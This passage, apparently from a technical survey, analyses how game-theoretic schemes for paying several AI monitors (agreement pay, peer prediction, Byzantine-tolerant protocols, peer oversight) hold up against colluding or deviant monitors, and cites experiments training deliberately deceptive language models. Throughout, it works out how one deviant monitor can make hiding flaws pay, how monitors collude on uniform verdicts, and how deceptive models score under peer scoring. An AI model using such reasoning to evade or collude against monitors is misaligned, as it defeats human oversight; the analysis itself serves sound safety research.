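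Rewarding monitors for agreement has the same weakness. Suppose monitor 1 found a flaw and monitor 2 did not. If both report honestly, their verdicts differ, so each gets at most one point, from monitor 3. If they agree to file the same verdict, each is sure of one point and may get another from monitor 3.

Immunity, the protection of the other agents' payoffs, can be stated in the same way. Let T be a group of up to t agents, xₜ whatever its members do, and sᵣ the strategies of everyone else. A set of strategies s is *t-immune* if

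uᵢ(xₜ, sᵣ) ≥ uᵢ(s)

for every agent i outside T, every such group and everything the group might do.

A protocol can be resilient without being immune. In Halpern's bargaining example, no coalition of any size gains by leaving the table, but if one agent leaves, the others get nothing. This risk grows with the number of agents. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaving, an agent that stays gets nothing about 4% of the time in a group of five and 63% of the time in a group of 100.

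Rewarding monitors by outcome works like the bargaining-table game. When all the monitors are honest, each gets one point, the maximum, so no coalition can gain by lying. But one monitor that always says "sound" can make the others lose their points.

A *(k,t)-robust* equilibrium combines the two requirements. It is t-immune, and no coalition K of up to k agents can gain by departing from it, even with the help of up to t others who may do anything. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, this means that there is no plan for which

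uᵢ(xₖ, xₜ, sᵣ) > uᵢ(sₖ, xₜ, sᵣ)

for every member i of K. The 2006 version is stricter and does not allow even one member to gain, because one agent might control the rest of its coalition. Eliaz's faulty agents correspond to the t agents here.

The 2007 definition also lets coalition members share what they know, which can matter more than agreeing on a plan. In one of its examples, a coalition of three cannot gain without sharing information, but all three gain once player 1 tells player 3 a private fact that player 3 can bet on.

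### Replacing a mediator with messages

Many problems are easy with a trusted *mediator*, who hears each agent in private and tells it what to do. In the *Byzantine agreement* problem, a general must order a group of soldiers to attack or retreat, but some of the soldiers may be traitors. All the loyal soldiers must do the same thing, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the order. A mediator could solve this by passing the general's order on to every soldier. The question is when agents can get the same result by *cheap talk*, which is messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and don't commit anyone to anything.

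The answer depends on the number of agents, n, and on the tools they have. In the table, a *punishment* is a way of acting that leaves every agent worse off than in the equilibrium, as long as all but k + t agents take part. Refusing to decide often works as a punishment. A *key registry* is a trusted record of each agent's digital signature. The last three columns give the smallest n that meets each condition when one agent is self-interested (k = 1) and t others behave arbitrarily.

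| Condition on n | What the agents need | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Private channels only | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment and known payoffs | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A broadcast channel | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a key registry | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the last three rows the guarantee is approximate, so an agent may still gain a very small amount by deviating. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* proves that the thresholds are tight, meaning that below each one, a mediator can solve some problem that the agents cannot solve with those tools. Other problems may need fewer agents.

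The protocols reproduce a mediator's equilibrium, so they can be no more robust than that equilibrium. For example, a key registry lets three agents replace the mediator, but a majority vote still needs five to withstand one faulty and one self-interested monitor. A mediator also cannot solve every problem. Suppose several agents, each holding a 0 or a 1, want to know whether their total is odd. As Abraham and colleagues point out, an agent can lie about its number, which gives everyone else the wrong answer, and then reverse that answer to get the correct one for itself.

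### Where the thresholds come from

A general and two lieutenants cannot guarantee agreement on an order if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the general, and hears from lieutenant 2 that the order was "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 has to attack. But the general may be the traitor and may have sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two cases apart, so he has to attack in both. In the second case, lieutenant 2 has to retreat by the same reasoning, and the loyal lieutenants do opposite things. More broadly, Byzantine agreement is impossible without extra tools when a third or more of the agents are traitors. Signatures help because they prevent lieutenant 2 from forging an order from the general.

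The protocols must also keep some information secret, since an agent that saw its colleagues' reports early could adjust its own. They do this by *secret sharing*. To hide a number, one chooses a random polynomial of degree m − 1 whose value at 0 is that number, and gives agent 1 its value at 1, agent 2 its value at 2, and so on. Any m of these shares determine the polynomial, and so the number, but fewer than m reveal nothing about it.

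The k + t possible deviants must not be able to work out the secret from their own shares, so m, the number of shares needed to recover it, has to be more than k + t. The other agents must be able to recover the secret even if all the deviants send false shares. Each false share is useless and can also cancel out a true one, so m can be at most n − 2(k + t). Some m meets both conditions only if n is greater than 3k + 3t.

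With seven agents and two deviants, for example, the secret can lie on a quadratic curve, which three shares determine. The five true shares all fit this curve. Any other quadratic passes through at most two of them, so it fits at most four shares even if it passes through both false ones, and the honest agents can tell which curve is right. With six agents, only four shares are true, and a wrong curve may also fit four, so the honest agents may be unable to tell which is right.

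In this example, a punishment reduces the number of agents needed by one. The protocol attaches checks that are likely to expose a false share, so a self-interested agent will at worst withhold its share. A missing share lowers the upper limit on m by one, whereas a false share lowers it by two, so the limit rises to n − k − 2t. This gives the second threshold, 2k + 3t. With a broadcast channel, the checks can also expose the arbitrary agents' false shares, which raises the limit to n − k − t and gives a threshold of 2k + 2t.

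Punishment cannot deter anyone in the last round. If every agent knows which round is last, one of them can learn the result in that round while misleading the others. Therefore, between the first two thresholds, no protocol with a fixed maximum length works in general.

Abraham and colleagues solve this by hiding which round counts. In each round, the shares encode the real secret with probability α and a meaningless zero otherwise, and the agents find out which only after exchanging them. If an agent withholds its share, the others stop for good. Suppose an agent gets V when everyone learns the secret, nothing when nobody does, and W at most when it learns the secret and some others don't. Withholding gives it at most αW on average, so it doesn't pay if

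α ≤ V / W.

If W is twice V, α can be a half and the protocol takes two rounds on average, rising to 20 rounds if W is 20 times V. The designer needs to know these payoffs, so the method works only on the k agents with known preferences. The protocol has to carry on despite missing or false shares from the t arbitrary agents.

*SNARE* (2026) still distinguishes rational agents from arbitrary ones. It defines "rational agreement" as a protocol that is safe against f arbitrary agents alone and also robust against some mixture of at least f + 1 rational and arbitrary agents.

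### What the thresholds take for granted

The 2007 paper acknowledges that its protocols replace trust in a mediator with trust in channels that nobody can intercept and, in the smallest groups, a key registry. The results also assume that messages arrive on schedule. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) studies messages that may arrive after any delay, so a slow agent looks the same as a silent one. In that setting, perfectly secure computation with t malicious agents requires more than 4t agents in total, instead of more than 3t.

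Less obviously, these protocols also assume that agents trying to follow them will succeed. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language models try to agree on a number when none of them cared which number it was. Even without a deviant, the groups did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. A few deviants reduced success further. Most failures were stalls and time-outs, and few involved agreement on a corrupted value. Ordinary software could exchange the messages for the models. But a company that trusts such software could usually have it count the votes too, and the software would then be acting as the mediator that the protocol was meant to replace.

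### Agreeing when some agents may crash

Faults can give other agents a reason to lie even when no agent is malicious. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) analyses a problem in which n agents, each preferring either 0 or 1, must agree on one value. Each agent ranks its preferred value first, the other value second, and no agreement last. The protocol must be fair, meaning that if c of the working agents prefer a value, that value must have at least a c/n chance of being chosen. The only faults are crashes, after which an agent sends nothing.

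Halpern and Vilaça prove that no fair protocol makes obedience best under every pattern of crashes, even if only one agent can crash. Suppose one agent prefers outcome 1 and the rest prefer 0. If that agent crashes before sending anything, the others must choose 0, because as far as they know everyone prefers 0. If it crashes after the decision, 1 sometimes wins. So if the crash is delayed one message at a time, some message must be the first to give 1 a chance of winning. The agent that receives this message prefers 0, so it gains by pretending that the message never arrived.

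This is consistent with the well-known protocols that reach agreement despite crashes, even if the lying agent is treated as just another fault. After agent 2's lie, the agents still agree, but on the value agent 2 wanted.

The result is more favourable if agents don't know which of them will crash or when, but know how likely each pattern of crashes is. Halpern and Vilaça then construct an equilibrium that tolerates f crashes among n agents whenever f + 1 is less than n, so five agents can tolerate three crashes. They assume that every agent is equally likely to crash and that information usually gets through.

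Their protocol picks an agent at random and adopts its value. If this is done in the obvious way, agent 1 can cheat when agent 2 crashes after messaging only agent 1. Agent 1 pretends to crash too, so that nobody else learns agent 2's value. In a group of five, this raises the chance of the group picking agent 1's value from 20% to at least 25%. To prevent this, the protocol ignores agents that seem to have crashed early, keeps the random numbers secret until the last round, and attaches random tags to messages as proof of receipt. An agent that detects an inconsistency declares that there is no agreement.

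That threat deters an agent that wants agreement, but a malicious agent could trigger the threatened outcome on purpose by sending contradictory messages. The protocol is therefore not immune to even one agent that behaves arbitrarily. It is also better suited to combining preferences than to establishing facts. If four of five monitors correctly report a flaw and the fifth does not, a random choice among them still follows the fifth monitor 20% of the time.

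### Safety in numbers

Some equilibria tolerate deviants without special design because each agent has little effect on the outcome. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, illustrate this with people deciding whether to go out during a pandemic. Staying at home is worth h, and going out is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of other people who are out. In equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 1 − h, which makes the two options equally good on average.

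If t people in a group of n go out regardless, going out becomes worse for everyone else by at most t/(n − 1), so nobody can gain more than that by changing plans. With one deviant, the limit is 0.25 in a group of five and 0.001 in a group of 1,001.

*Fault tolerance in large games* proves more general versions. If no agent can change another's payoff by much, following any Nash equilibrium remains approximately optimal for the other agents even when the number of deviants is proportional to the total number of agents. If payoffs depend on how many agents choose each action, but not on which agents choose it, at least one equilibrium tolerates a number of deviants proportional to the square root of the total.

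Agreement pay can withstand more deviants in a larger group. Suppose t of a monitor's n − 1 colleagues always say "sound", and the rest are honest and each have an 80% chance of having the same finding as the monitor. A monitor that finds a flaw expects to match 0.8(n − 1 − t) colleagues by reporting it and t + 0.2(n − 1 − t) by hiding it. Honesty is better as long as t is below 0.375(n − 1). One deviant is therefore enough to make lying the better choice in a group of three, but it takes two in a group of five and 38 in a group of 101. Gradwohl and Kalai call this number the *defection index* of an equilibrium. A high index is less reassuring if the monitors are copies that share a fault, since the number of deviants then grows with the group.

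Outcome pay benefits less reliably. One vote can sometimes turn a right decision into a wrong one, however many monitors there are, and everybody then loses a point, so the stronger of the two theorems does not apply. The weaker theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium is tolerant, and in that equilibrium every monitor may say "sound" whatever it finds.

### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

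A large majority vote is safe from one deviant because no single agent decides the outcome. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) take almost the opposite approach and look for arrangements in which each of several agents could have prevented any harm by acting alone.

In this model, agents act in sequence. An agent is *responsible* for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A mechanism ensures *peer k-oversight* if every harmful outcome it can produce has at least k responsible agents. A simultaneous majority vote can leave no agent responsible. If all five monitors vote to release a flawed program, none of them could have stopped the release alone.

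In the main example, six factories discharge waste in order, F1 to F6, into three lakes, A, B and C. F1 and F4 can use lake A or B, F2 and F5 can use B or C, and F3 and F6 can use C or A. The fish in a lake die if four factories discharge into it. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it can always prevent harm, but nobody can stop it from causing harm.

Now suppose three agents control two factories each: F1 and F4, F2 and F5, and F3 and F6. If the first three discharges go into three different lakes, no lake can receive four discharges. Otherwise one lake has received two, and only that lake can still receive four. Exactly two of the remaining factories can discharge into it, and they belong to different agents. Either agent can save the fish by sending its factory's discharge to the other lake that factory can use, so the arrangement ensures two-oversight.

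Two agents are enough to do the same. If Pink controls F1 to F3 and Purple controls F4 to F6, either agent can put one discharge into each lake, and the other can then add at most two to any lake. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control ensures k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too.

The proof gives each point in the process a rank, which is 0 for harmful outcomes and infinite for safe ones. No step lowers the rank by more than one, and at every decision at least one available step does not lower it. If the process starts at rank k or higher, the designer can give agent 1 all the decisions at rank 1, agent 2 those at rank 2, and so on up to k. To reach harm, the process has to pass down through each of these ranks, so each of the k agents has to make a choice it could have avoided. The designer can compute the highest possible ranks in polynomial time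 and use them to determine whether k-oversight is possible and how to divide control.

Mohsen and Naumov write that two-oversight provides a defence against "a single rogue agent". That is true only if the other agent uses its power. If Purple is the rogue, Pink can protect the fish only by spreading its own discharges before Purple has done anything suspicious, because Pink has no moves left once Purple starts filling a lake.

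The model also assumes that agents see every earlier step and know which outcomes are harmful. A monitor that can stop a release won't know to do so if it doesn't recognise the flaw. If each monitor can stop a release alone, a deviant can also block sound programs, and the definition does not count such blocking as harm.

The model contains no payoffs, so we can't tell from it whether Pink has any reason to be careful. Suppose that Pink loses 1 by spreading its discharges and would lose 20 if the fish died. Suppose also that Pink sees a 2% chance that Purple is a rogue and otherwise trusts it to keep the fish alive. Spreading the discharges then saves Pink 0.4 on average, which is less than the 1 it loses, so Pink won't do it, and a rogue Purple can kill the fish. To make care worthwhile, the designer would have to raise Pink's loss from dead fish above 50.

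## Scoring models against one another's reports

To give a monitor a reason to be careful, a designer has to base the monitor's reward on something observable. If nobody can check the program, the best evidence about one monitor's verdict may be the verdicts of the others. *Peer scoring*, which economists also call peer prediction, bases each monitor's reward on the others' verdicts. The simplest form is agreement pay, and more careful forms avoid some of the faults of agreement pay.

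### Turning a verdict into a forecast

Rewarding monitors for agreement discourages them from reporting anything rare. Suppose one part in ten has a flaw, and a monitor that finds one estimates a 40% chance that another monitor found one too. As before, the monitor scores better on average by lying and reporting no flaw.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this problem for people who rate products and vendors. Each rater reports only their own finding. The system calculates what someone with that finding would expect another rater to report, then scores this forecast against the other rater's actual report. In the example, a verdict of "flawed" counts as a forecast that a colleague has a 40% chance of reporting a flaw, and a verdict of "sound" lowers that forecast to about 7%.

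The score comes from a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a monitor that hides a flaw loses, on average, the square of the gap between its forecast and its belief, (0.40 − 0.07)², or about 0.11. It loses the same amount if it invents one. A monitor therefore gets its best expected score by reporting honestly, even when it expects to be in the minority.

The proof holds only if peers are honest, because the forecast is about what the colleague will report. A monitor that has found a flaw assigns a 40% probability to the colleague having found one too, but this equals the probability of a "flawed" report only if the colleague is honest. As Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic note in *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), accuracy is therefore only an equilibrium, whereas it is a dominant strategy when the truth is known.

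Suppose the company scores each of three monitors against a randomly chosen colleague, and monitor 3 always says "sound". If monitor 1 finds a flaw, monitor 3's presence halves the chance that the colleague reports one, from 40% to 20%. That is closer to 7% than to 40%, so monitor 1 does better by hiding the flaw. Adding a fourth monitor that is honest would raise the chance to 27%, which is closer to 40%, so monitor 1 would do better by reporting the flaw.

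Adding monitors doesn't help if every colleague ignores its own findings when it reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that when the report used to score an agent is unrelated to that agent's own finding, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one. As under agreement pay, the monitors may even prefer that they all ignore their findings. If every monitor always says "sound", each scores −0.004, compared with an average of −0.08 when all are honest, and none gains by switching.

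The designer also has to know what each finding implies about the other reports. Faltings and colleagues relax this requirement with a scheme that needs a good estimate of what agents believe before they look, but not of how each finding changes those beliefs. The scheme assumes that agents don't collude, and that one agent's finding raises the probability of others finding the same thing by a larger proportion than the probability of their finding anything else.

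### An example with two types

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what agents do as well as what they report. In their example, a situation is equally likely to be high or low, and two agents each have a type, H or L. If the situation is high, both agents are type H. If it is low, one agent is type H and the other is type L, with each equally likely to be type L. The designer wants both agents to take a high action in the high situation and a low action in the low one, but the agents always prefer the high action.

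The agents report their types, and the designer tells both to take the high action only if both report H. Part of each agent's reward cancels its gain from the high action, so its incentives depend only on its score.

A type H agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other is also H. A type L agent is certain that the other is H. The score is twice the probability that an agent's report implies for the other's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the implied probabilities. For a report of H, that sum is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, so the score is 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if the other agent reports H. The full set of scores is:

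| Agent's own report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a type H agent expects (2/3 × 7/9) + (1/3 × 1/9) = 5/9 from telling the truth and (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 1) = 1/3 from lying. A type L agent gets 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases.

The same method works for any finite list of types, as long as no two types of an agent have the same beliefs about the others. A false report may also benefit an agent by changing the actions that follow. If that benefit is at most M, and a lie always lowers the expected score by at least δ, the designer can offset the benefit by multiplying all scores by at least M/δ.

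### How much suspicion honesty can survive

The proof covers only honest peers, but the table of scores also covers dishonest ones. Against an agent that always reports H, a type H agent gets 7/9 for telling the truth and 1 for lying, so it scores higher by lying.

Usually an agent would only suspect this. Reporting H instead of L gains 10/9 if the other agent reports L and loses 2/9 if it reports H, so H is the better report if the chance that the other reports L is more than 1/6. This threshold is halfway between the chances of L that the two reports imply, 1/3 for H and 0 for L, because a quadratic score is higher on average for the forecast closer to what the agent believes.

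Let q be the chance that the other agent is a deviant, and suppose it is otherwise honest.

- A type H agent expects an honest colleague to report L with probability 1/3. If the deviant always says H, this falls to (1 − q)/3, which is at least 1/6 as long as q is at most 1/2.
- A type L agent expects an honest colleague never to report L. If the deviant always says L, the chance rises to q, so honesty is best only while q is at most 1/6.

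These are the worst deviants for each type. If q is at most 1/6, both types should stay honest however the deviant reports. Larger rewards don't raise this limit, since they multiply the gain from lying by the same factor as the gain from honesty. With spot checks, by contrast, a larger penalty can outweigh a fixed gain.

The honest agent's response to a deviant can reduce accuracy as much as the deviant does. When both agents are honest, they always take the right action. Suppose agent 2 always says H but still takes the action it is told to take. If agent 1 stays honest, the agents make mistakes only when agent 2 is really an L, and they are right 75% of the time. But agent 1 scores best by always saying L. Both agents then always take the low action and are right 50% of the time, which the designer could have achieved without asking for reports.

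### One disobedient agent

Bergemann and colleagues' scheme deters disobedience by setting every agent's reward to minus infinity if any one of them disobeys. If one agent is going to disobey whatever the others report, the others get minus infinity whether they report honestly or lie, so they have no reason to prefer honesty.

A disobedient agent can even give the others a reason to lie. Suppose agent 2 reports honestly but always takes the high action. If agent 1 is type L, it knows agent 2 is type H. If agent 1 reports L, the designer calls for the low action, agent 2 disobeys, and both get minus infinity. If agent 1 falsely reports H, the designer calls for the high action, which agent 2 takes anyway, and agent 1 scores 7/9. Agent 1 will therefore lie, and both agents will take the high action in the low situation.

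In this example, the designer could solve the problem by penalising only the agent that disobeys. Bergemann and colleagues present the general scheme as a benchmark and suggest that it might motivate more robust mechanisms that depend less on the details of agents' beliefs.

### Peer scoring with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer scoring to real models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. Another model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer (the target) is, both before and after seeing another participant's answer (the source). The source's score is

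ln P(target, given source) − ln P(target),

which is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. The participants take turns in both roles. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior about how answers are related. Under that assumption, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. This removes one reason to give empty answers. If all the models always answered "sound", their answers would give no information to an expert that had come to expect them, and all the models would score zero.

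A deviant can still reverse the incentive. In the example with rare flaws, suppose the target always answers "sound" but the expert treats it as honest. A source that reports a flaw lowers the expert's estimate of the probability that the target will answer "sound" from 90% to 60%, and scores ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. If the source hides the flaw, the estimate rises to 93% and the source scores +0.04. If the expert's estimates fully accounted for the target's behavior, both scores would be zero.

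Models trained on different data will not share a prior exactly. A second theorem lets priors differ, as long as participants and experts draw them independently from the same distribution and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately optimal with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here ε is the most an agent can gain by deviating, |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and L₀ limits how much the priors disagree. With four possible answers, I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may work too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

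The experiments used much smaller groups. For the training test, Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the right answers. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive. The only expert had 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments.

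Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive models. Direct judgments did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer scores worked better as the size gap grew, including at gaps of more than 100 times. They explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer itself, while a weak one has to rely on the source. A misleading source therefore harms the weak expert's predictions more and gets a lower score. They found the same trend with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

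The method was less reliable with other combinations of models and subjects. Depending on the pair of expert and participant models, the honest copy of a participant outscored its deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, higher scores went with slightly less accurate answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on questions with known answers, so the method still requires some verified answers.

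Their theorems concern a participant that deceives alone, and they say that collusion needs further research. An additional experiment varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four:

| Deceptive models out of four | Expert with 7 billion parameters | Expert with 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest models score higher | Honest models score higher |
| 2 | Deceptive models score higher | Honest models score higher |
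| 3 | Deceptive models score higher | Results differ between tests |

For the smaller expert, they also compared each participant's score with what it would have scored if it alone had changed its behaviour. Honesty scored higher overall, even with three deceptive models. This is the most encouraging evidence that an honest model's incentive can survive deviant peers. But the deceptive models were following a general instruction to mislead, not trying to make honesty the lower-scoring choice for anyone else. The calculation above shows how a simpler deviant, an agent that says "sound" every time, could do that.

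### Schemes called dominantly truthful

Many of these problems arise because the designer assumes a fixed relation between the agents' reports. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) avoids this assumption by having agents report on many similar tasks, so that the reports themselves show how two agents' verdicts are related.

For monitors 1 and 2, the company counts the tasks on which both said "flawed" (a), only monitor 1 did (b), only monitor 2 did (c), and neither did (d). It then calculates ad − bc, the determinant of the two-by-two table of these counts. The result tends to be positive if the monitors usually agree, negative if they usually disagree, and zero if their verdicts are unrelated. The company does this for two separate batches of tasks and pays monitor 1 the product of the two results. Monitor 1's total pay is the sum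 of these products over all its colleagues.

On average, the payment for one pair is proportional to

D² × h₁² × h₂².

D is the determinant that the true findings would give. For each monitor, h is the chance that it reports "flawed" after finding a flaw, minus the chance that it does so after finding none. An honest monitor has an h of 1, one that hides half the flaws it finds has an h of 0.5, and one that always reports "sound" has an h of 0. Monitor 1 controls only h₁, and h₁² can't exceed 1, so honesty is optimal for it whatever h₂ is.

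If monitor 3 always reports "sound", monitor 1 gets no reward from being paired with it, whatever monitor 1 reports. Monitor 1's incentive to be honest comes from its pairing with monitor 2, and monitor 3 doesn't weaken that incentive. Ordinary rewards for agreement and the forecasting scheme both fail in this case.

Under the "dominantly truthful" guarantee, honesty is strictly better than most lies only if the agent believes that at least one peer with related information is honest. If monitors 2 and 3 both always say "sound", monitor 1 gets zero for any report. A monitor that reverses every verdict has an h of −1 and gets the same pay as an honest one. The company would need outside information, such as whether flaws are rare, to tell honest reports from reversed ones.

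Kong's scheme needs only four tasks when there are two possible verdicts, whereas earlier schemes needed an unlimited number for an exact guarantee. With so few tasks, the payment is noisy. If half the parts have flaws and two honest monitors agree 80% of the time, each earns 1 from the pairing about 10% of the time, loses 1 about 1% of the time, and otherwise gets nothing.

The guarantee also requires each of the other agents to use the same strategy on every task, base its report only on its own finding, and not communicate with other agents, but deviants need not obey these rules.

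Suppose monitor 3 could guess which tasks were in which batch, and reported honestly in one batch and reversed its verdicts in the other. The two determinants would then tend to have opposite signs. An honest monitor 1 would lose money on average when scored against monitor 3, and could avoid the loss by always saying "sound". Kong defends the assumption that each agent uses the same strategy on every task by having each agent receive the tasks in its own random order, which would make such guessing hard.

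A deviant that bases its reports on something everyone can see is harder to guard against. Suppose half the files are long, length has nothing to do with flaws, and monitor 3 says "flawed" for every long file. With half the files flawed and 80% agreement between honest monitors, D is 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15. If monitor 1 is honest, it earns an amount proportional to 0.15², or 0.0225, from monitor 2 and nothing from monitor 3. If it reports by length instead, it earns nothing from monitor 2 but 0.25², or 0.0625, from monitor 3, which is almost three times as much. One deviant is therefore enough to remove the incentive for honesty in a group of three, if monitor 1 notices the pattern. Kong cites work by Gao and co-authors on such "cheap signals", including the case where participants collude to answer with the first letter of the question.

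### When a limited share of agents are adversaries

Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) point out that adversarial reports can damage other agents' incentives as well as the quality of the results. Some peer-scoring schemes guarantee honesty as long as the share of adversaries stays below a limit.

Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, study users who each train a classifier on private data and share it with a company. The company scores each classifier against another user's. It pays if the two classifiers agree on one item, and subtracts a payment if the first classifier's answer on a second item matches the other's answer on a third. A classifier that always gives the same answer earns nothing, because it matches the other equally often in both comparisons.

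For a task with two possible answers, let a classifier's quality be 1 minus its two error rates, which are its rate of missed flaws and its rate of false alarms in the monitoring example. A perfect classifier has a quality of 1, a constant one 0, and one that is always wrong −1. Suppose honest users' classifiers have quality h and the best possible classifier has quality h*. The most damaging adversary reverses the best classifier's answers, for a quality of −h*. If a share γ of users are adversaries, a randomly chosen classifier has an average quality of

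(1 − γ)h − γh*.

Honesty pays as long as this is positive, because matching a random peer is then still evidence of being right. Rearranging gives Liu and Wei's condition:

(1 − γ)/γ > h*/h.

If honest classifiers are as good as the best possible one, γ must be below 50%. When h* is 0.9, the limit falls to 40% if h is 0.6 and to 25% if h is 0.3. The protection is therefore weakest on difficult tasks, where honest monitors make the most mistakes.

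In a small group, the relevant share is the share among an agent's colleagues. One adversary among three monitors makes up half of an honest monitor's colleagues, which is too many. With four monitors it makes up a third, which is acceptable if h* is less than twice h. An agent that always reports "sound" does less harm than this worst case because its quality is 0, so it weakens the incentive to be honest but can't reverse it.

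Liu and Wei tested the scoring with 30% adversaries on two sets of images. On handwritten digits, which their classifiers identified more than 99% of the time, scores fell steadily as a user misreported more answers. On photographs of objects, where one classifier was 62% accurate and the other 77%, scores still tended to fall but fluctuated more. This fits the condition, which leaves less room for adversaries when honest classifiers are less accurate.

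Liu and Wei's simplest version also assumes that honest users make independent errors, but the errors of Kohli's nine judges were clearly not independent. If several monitors tend to miss the same subtle flaw, a monitor that finds the flaw may score better by hiding it, even if all the others are honest.

A company may also be able to check a few items itself. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show how a manager can use a few such checks to select most of the good items when an unknown group of raters behaves arbitrarily. The number of checks doesn't grow with the number of raters. But they assume the reliable raters are honest, so their model doesn't address whether the deviants would give those raters a reason to lie.

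### Mixed crowds and agents that learn

Monitors may also differ in ability without any of them being adversaries. In *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021) consider a crowd in which experts can give precise probabilities and others can say only which outcome is more likely. The designer doesn't know which agents are experts. Their two schemes give each agent a reason to report what it knows in the form it knows it, so a weak monitor gains nothing by inventing a precise figure. However, honesty is only a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so the guarantee assumes that all the other agents, expert or not, are honest.

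If peer scores serve as training rewards, what agents learn from them also matters. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) analyses two agents, Alice and Bob, who report on a long series of tasks. Each gains a point for matching the other's current report and loses a point for matching the other's previous report.

Learners are commonly assumed to have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run no fixed strategy would have earned them noticeably more on average. Feng and colleagues prove that this does not ensure honesty. For any scheme that bases payments on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret learners end up ignoring their own findings.

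They get a better result for learners that choose strategies by their accumulated rewards and increasingly favour the best one. Both agents end up either honest or reversing every report. Once honesty has earned more for both, the agents are honest more often, which makes honesty earn still more. The original proof had a gap, and the revised theorem adds the condition that the chance of choosing any other strategy must fall quickly enough as one strategy's lead grows. The simulations don't test the theorem, because they did not satisfy its assumption about how the agents' findings are correlated.

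The theorem assumes that both agents learn. If Bob doesn't learn and always says "sound", his current and previous reports are the same, so Alice gets zero whatever she says. Training then gives her no incentive to become more or less honest.

If Bob reverses every finding, Alice scores higher by reversing hers too than by reporting honestly. With half the parts flawed and 80% agreement between their findings, an honest Alice matches Bob's current report 20% of the time and his previous one 50% of the time, so her average score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If she reverses her reports, her average is +0.3. A company that used these scores as training rewards would teach an honest model to report the opposite of what it found.

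## One model shaping another's rewards

Alice's rewards depended on what Bob reported. A model's reward can also depend on what another model does, or another model can choose the reward. Besides the peer scoring described above, Bergemann and colleagues propose one mechanism of each kind. The first has only one equilibrium, so the agents cannot settle on a worse one. The second makes honesty strictly better than any lie. Both proofs assume that the agents respond to their rewards, so the calculations below of what a deviant would do are new.

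### Tying two agents' rewards together

Suppose each half of a program needs θ weeks of testing. Two agents know θ, and each sets the testing time for one half. Agent 1 wants to test for b₁ weeks more than needed, and agent 2 for b₂ weeks more. If they choose a₁ and a₂ weeks, agent 1 loses (a₁ − θ − b₁)², agent 2 loses (a₂ − θ − b₂)², and the company loses (a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)².

The company knows neither θ nor the biases. It does know that the biases point in opposite directions and how the size of one depends on the other. In the simplest case, b₂ = −b₁, the rewards Bergemann and colleagues propose reduce to a penalty for disagreement, which both agents pay:

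½(1/η − 1)D², where D = a₂ − a₁.

The company chooses η, and a smaller η means a steeper penalty. Each agent then does best by moving from its preferred action towards the other's:

a₁ − θ = b₁ + ½(1/η − 1)D

a₂ − θ = b₂ − ½(1/η − 1)D.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D = η(b₂ − b₁), and substituting this back gives errors of ηb₁ and −ηb₁. If b₁ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, each agent is off by 0.02 weeks instead of 0.2, and the company's loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. The loss approaches zero as η approaches zero.

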